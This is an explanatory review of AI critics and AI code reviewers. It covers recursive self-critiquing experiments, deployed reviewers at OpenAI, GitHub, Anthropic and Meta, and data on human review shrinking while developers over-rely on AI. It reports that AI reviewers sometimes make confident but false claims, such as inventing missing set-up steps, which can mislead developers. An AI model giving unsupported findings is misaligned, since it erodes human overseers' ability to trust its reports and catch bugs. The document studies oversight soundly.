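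Experiments with model judges can find problems cheaply, such as a critic that makes confident claims without support, before researchers pay people to test the critic. To justify using the model's results in place of people's, researchers would have to show people and the model the same answers and critiques, then check that the same critiques change their verdicts. Similar average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the critiques that mislead people might differ from those that mislead the model.

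### Criticising the critique

If a judge can't tell whether a critique is right, another critic could criticise the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that each further level is easier again. For example, a long proof is hard to review, but a critique of it has already picked out the step that matters. If so, a person who couldn't review an answer directly might still supervise it by judging a critique several levels up.

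In these experiments, a first-level critic reads a question and two answers, explains which reasoning is sound, and gives its own answer. A second-level critic also reads two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques as well. Each level takes more work than the last. One third-level verdict requires seven pieces of work: two answers, two first-level critiques, two second-level critiques and the final critique.

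The team recruited 32 graduates to answer and criticise exam questions, with 64 questions per subject. The table compares the accuracy of one person at each level with that of a majority vote that takes about as much work as one third-level verdict.

| | Answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one person | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Mathematics, majority vote | 85.9% | 88.3% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
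| English reading, one person | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| English reading, majority vote | 57.0% | 63.3% | 63.0% | 67.2% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but most of the rise in mathematics came from the extra work. Seven people who answered independently and voted reached 85.9%, so criticism added about eight points, or five questions out of 64. The last level added fewer than two questions over a vote among second-level critics. On a Chinese reading test that stopped at the second level, critiques of critiques scored the same as a vote among first-level critiques (84.4%).

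People also judged answers and critiques written by AI models, on questions where the models outperformed people. A first-level critique by a person was more accurate than the model's answers in all four tests. For example, people critiquing the larger model's answers to hard mathematics questions were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the model's answers and 43.8% for people working alone. At the third level, however, accuracy fell in three of the four tests. The changes were only two to five points, which could be noise with so few questions, but they don't support the claim that each level is easier.

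Models did worse at critiquing critiques. Across several models and five datasets, criticism at any level usually failed to improve on the original answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues also examined how two models behaved when one of a critic's two inputs was right and the other wrong, which is where a critic is most needed.

| Share of correct verdicts | Critique | Critique of critique | Third level |
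|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |

Gemma improved slightly with each level, but only to about the accuracy of picking one of the two inputs at random. Qwen did not improve, and when both inputs were wrong, it found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. These are small, old models, and current ones would probably do better.

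Training helps with at least one level, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier showed. But checking a critique is a narrower task than reviewing the answer. Someone who reads only the critique can catch an invented error, but they have to go back to the answer to find an error the critic missed.

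## What happens when critics review real software?

Critics are used most heavily in code review. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and revises it in response to reviewers' comments before someone merges it into the project. AI reviewers comment alongside human ones. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. This is a far bigger test than any experiment, but nobody knows how many bugs those changes contained, so companies mostly report how programmers responded to comments rather than what share of the bugs the reviewer caught.

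### From CriticGPT to a working reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's reviewer as part of Codex, the company's coding agent. They drew on CriticGPT but considered it unsuitable for everyday use because it was designed for simpler tasks. A change to a large project can look correct by itself and still break something in a file it doesn't touch. The new reviewer can therefore search all of the project's files and run code to test suspected errors, and it also reasons before it comments.

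Without special training, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code. Training it for code review helped further. People also judged comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw little more than the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. The two reviewers apparently differed in both their training and what they could see, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

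The team deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. Programmers stop using a slow or noisy reviewer, and then it catches nothing. Their rule, given earlier, weighs the time a comment might save against the time it might waste. It implies a minimum chance of being right:

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{checking}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

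The first row of the table uses the numbers from the earlier example, which give 25/75, or one in three. Every row assumes that a false alarm wastes 15 minutes.

| Time a correct comment saves | Time to check it | Minimum chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 33% |
| 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 23% |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 71% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |

The last row shows why nitpicks are a problem. If checking a comment takes as much time as it could save, the programmer gains nothing, even when the comment is certain to be right. The second row shows the value of evidence, since a reviewer that supplies a failing test can usefully raise less certain suspicions. The right balance also varies between projects. A typo in a code comment may matter in a public library but not in a researcher's private notebook, so OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance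 with written instructions.

In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive, though the people who react may not be typical.

### What a code change proves

If an author changes the code after a review comment, they probably read the comment and thought it worth acting on. That is better evidence than a thumbs-up, but it doesn't prove the comment was right. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee described AI comments that looked plausible but made no sense, so people changed the code to follow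 them and introduced problems. An author may also comply because it is quicker than arguing, especially when a coding agent will write the fix.

The lack of a change doesn't prove that a comment was wrong, either. The author may accept the risk, postpone the fix or abandon the pull request. People might abandon AI-written changes more readily because they put less work into them, which could explain some of the gap between 46% and 53%. The reviewer may also be worse at judging Codex's code, as OpenAI's test of review effort suggested, and this could contribute to the gap. Neither percentage counts bugs that the reviewer didn't comment on.

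### How developers answered 54,713 comments

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects on GitHub, and counted a comment as resolved if somebody on the project had marked its discussion as resolved.

| Reviewer | Comments | Resolved | Functional defects, as a share of resolved comments |
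|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GitHub) | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 2,267 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

The figure for Codex is close to OpenAI's own, although one counts resolved discussions and the other counts code changes. The ranking doesn't make Copilot the best reviewer. Many of its resolved comments concerned documentation or another way to write the same code, and a reviewer that reported only spelling mistakes might get nearly all its comments resolved. The paper's counts imply that developers acted on about 67% of comments about what the code does and 74% of comments about how easy it is to maintain. This difference is too small to explain the whole gap between Copilot and Codex. Differences between the projects, or in how each tool fits into a team's work, may explain more. (The paper gives December 2023 as the cut-off for its pull requests,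 over a year before GitHub launched Copilot's reviewer, so the date is presumably a mistake.)

Developers can also mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Since August, GitHub (2026) has let them select "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason when they resolve a Copilot comment. Counts of these reasons would be much more informative than a single resolution rate.

To find out why comments stayed unresolved, Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had replied to the AI.

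| Author's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but didn't mark it as resolved | 114 |
| The code is intentional | 112 |
| The comment is incorrect | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| Needs more discussion | 36 |
| Passed to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Useful, but for later | 25 |
| An acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already deals with this | 12 |
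| Not worth a serious answer | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

Nearly a quarter of these "unresolved" comments had been useful, but 79 were incorrect or had missed something already in the code. One reviewer warned that a change had removed necessary set-up steps, but those steps had never existed. Another reported an unhandled input when the code to handle it was four lines above. These 79 cases are 17% of the discussions, but that figure can't be taken as the three tools' false-alarm rate, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received any reply, and developers may be more likely to answer some kinds of mistake than others.

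The 112 intentional cases are a different kind of failure. In one, the reviewer flagged an alert for staying on the screen until the next page load, which was what the developer wanted. The reviewer may have described the behaviour correctly but missed its purpose. Searching the repository won't reveal the purpose if nobody wrote it down.

Comments that included a ready-made code change were useful to developers more often than those that didn't (75.5% against 64.6%). The suggested code may have made those comments easier to act on without making them more accurate. Suggested code can also slow down reviewers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at changes when AI-written fixes were displayed. In a second trial, the fixes were shown to the code's authors but collapsed for reviewers, and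 review times did not increase.

### Reviewers at GitHub, Anthropic and Meta

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on the site. Its developers first aimed for thoroughness but later decided, like OpenAI, that programmers wanted fewer, more important comments. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews and averages about 5.1 comments per review. GitHub chose a more advanced reasoning model that raised positive feedback by 6%, even though it made reviews take 16% longer.

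Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a slower and more expensive design. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the reported bugs to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25, and a person still decides whether to approve the change. The tool found problems in 84% of Anthropic's pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 each, and in 31% of those with under 50. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

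Before Anthropic introduced the tool, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and now 54% do. This increase doesn't measure how many more bugs engineers fix. Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which is far below the false-alarm rates in the controlled tests described earlier. The checking step may partly explain the difference, but engineers may also leave wrong findings unmarked. In the public projects, most unresolved comments got no answer. The true rate of wrong findings is therefore probably higher than 1%.

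*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares 2,000 AI comments with the human reviewers' comments that code authors act on. The AI reviewer wrote too much about style and best practice and too little about correctness, security and performance. The team's replacement, ARCTIC, also tries to check whether changes written by a coding agent match what the developer wanted. It infers what the developer wanted from their conversation with the agent and separately describes what the new code does, without seeing that conversation. It then compares the two and scores how far the code has drifted from the request. On 118 changes, its scores agreed closely with people's.

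Another part of ARCTIC ranks the sections of a change that most need human attention. One pass proposes sections, and a second rejects any whose alleged problem is wrong, trivial or contrary to the developer's intention. Unlike most of the reviewers above, this part helps a person decide where to look in a change too long to read closely.

### More code than people can read

Companies want such tools because coding agents have made code much faster to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose management had told engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

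| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Human work increased even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. In this company, then, AI review partly replaced human review instead of only adding to it.

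The trend is different in public projects, where Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that people were checking more of the agent-written code. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share was about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had asked the agent to write them. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if those checks count as review, but less if they count as authors checking their own work.

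AI review doesn't seem to have relieved the pressure on reviewers either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Yet 78% of those who used AI said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. Both findings could be true if AI improves each review while coding agents keep adding to the queue. But the developers were judging their own reviews, and reviewers don't usually learn which bugs they missed.

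### When a clean review is taken as a guarantee

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a review with no comments as proof that a change is safe. Tuning a reviewer for precision makes this mistake more harmful. The reviewer doesn't report problems it has low confidence in, and the programmer can't distinguish this from a thorough check that found nothing.

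Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious bug. A human reviewer working alone catches 50 of them, and an AI reviewer catches 40. If they work independently, the human should also catch half of the 60 bugs the AI misses, leaving 30 uncaught. But if the human approves whatever the AI doesn't criticise, 60 go uncaught, compared with 50 without the AI. A useful critic can therefore make software worse if people stop reading the code themselves.

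Developers are aware that they can rely too much on AI review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The developers offered useful strategies for most of the problems with AI review, such as making several passes over a change or adding the team's own rules, but none for over-reliance.

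Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that got past several human and automated reviews as well as the company's tests. The bug came from a change meant to save money by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the change deleted that reasoning at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug reached users on 26 March 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

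Anthropic later reran its review tool on the faulty pull requests. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The bug arose from how several systems interacted, so the case supports OpenAI's argument that a reviewer needs to see more than the changed lines. But it is one bug, and the engineers already knew it was there. To show that the newer set-up reviews code better, they would also have to count its false alarms on sound changes.

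### Do fewer bugs reach users?

Code review is partly meant to stop bugs before they reach users, but few studies measure whether it does. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI reviewer significantly shortened reviews. Shorter reviews are a benefit only if engineers still catch as many bugs. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 papers and recommends that future evaluations build and run the code, for instance to check whether it passes its tests.

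OpenAI says it has seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix, but it gives no number. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to changes that their own authors reviewed with ARCTIC's help. This is encouraging, but how strong this evidence is depends on how many such changes there were and how long defects usually take to appear.

He and colleagues looked for damage in two ways. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, even though people were reading less of the code. They can't rule out a slower decline, because neither measure counts failures that users experience or code that becomes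 harder to maintain.

The best figures on harm to users come from another system at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which can approve and merge some code changes without a human reviewer. A separate model first estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. An AI reviewer then reads the code and approves the change only if it is highly confident and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as new tests or the removal of unused code. Some changes made by fixed scripts skip this AI review because engineers have already approved the scripts.

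RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. But RADAR handles only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these differences don't show that it reviews code better than people do.

An example in the paper shows how much difference this selection could make. The risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, six are among the 100 flagged changes (6%) and four are among the other 900 (0.44%). The flagged changes are therefore more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the unflagged ones, before any AI reviewer reads them. RADAR is usually stricter than this, considering only the safest 5% of human-written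 changes and the safest 20% or 50% of those made by AI tools.

Adams and colleagues also relaxed one of RADAR's risk limits, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reverts and incidents remained rare. They did not randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or human reviewers, so their results don't show how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented. A footnote appears to say that experts examined the incidents and concluded that human reviewers would have caught none of them. If so, the results are good evidence that many low-risk changes don't need human review, but little evidence of how well an AI reviewer finds bugs in risky ones.
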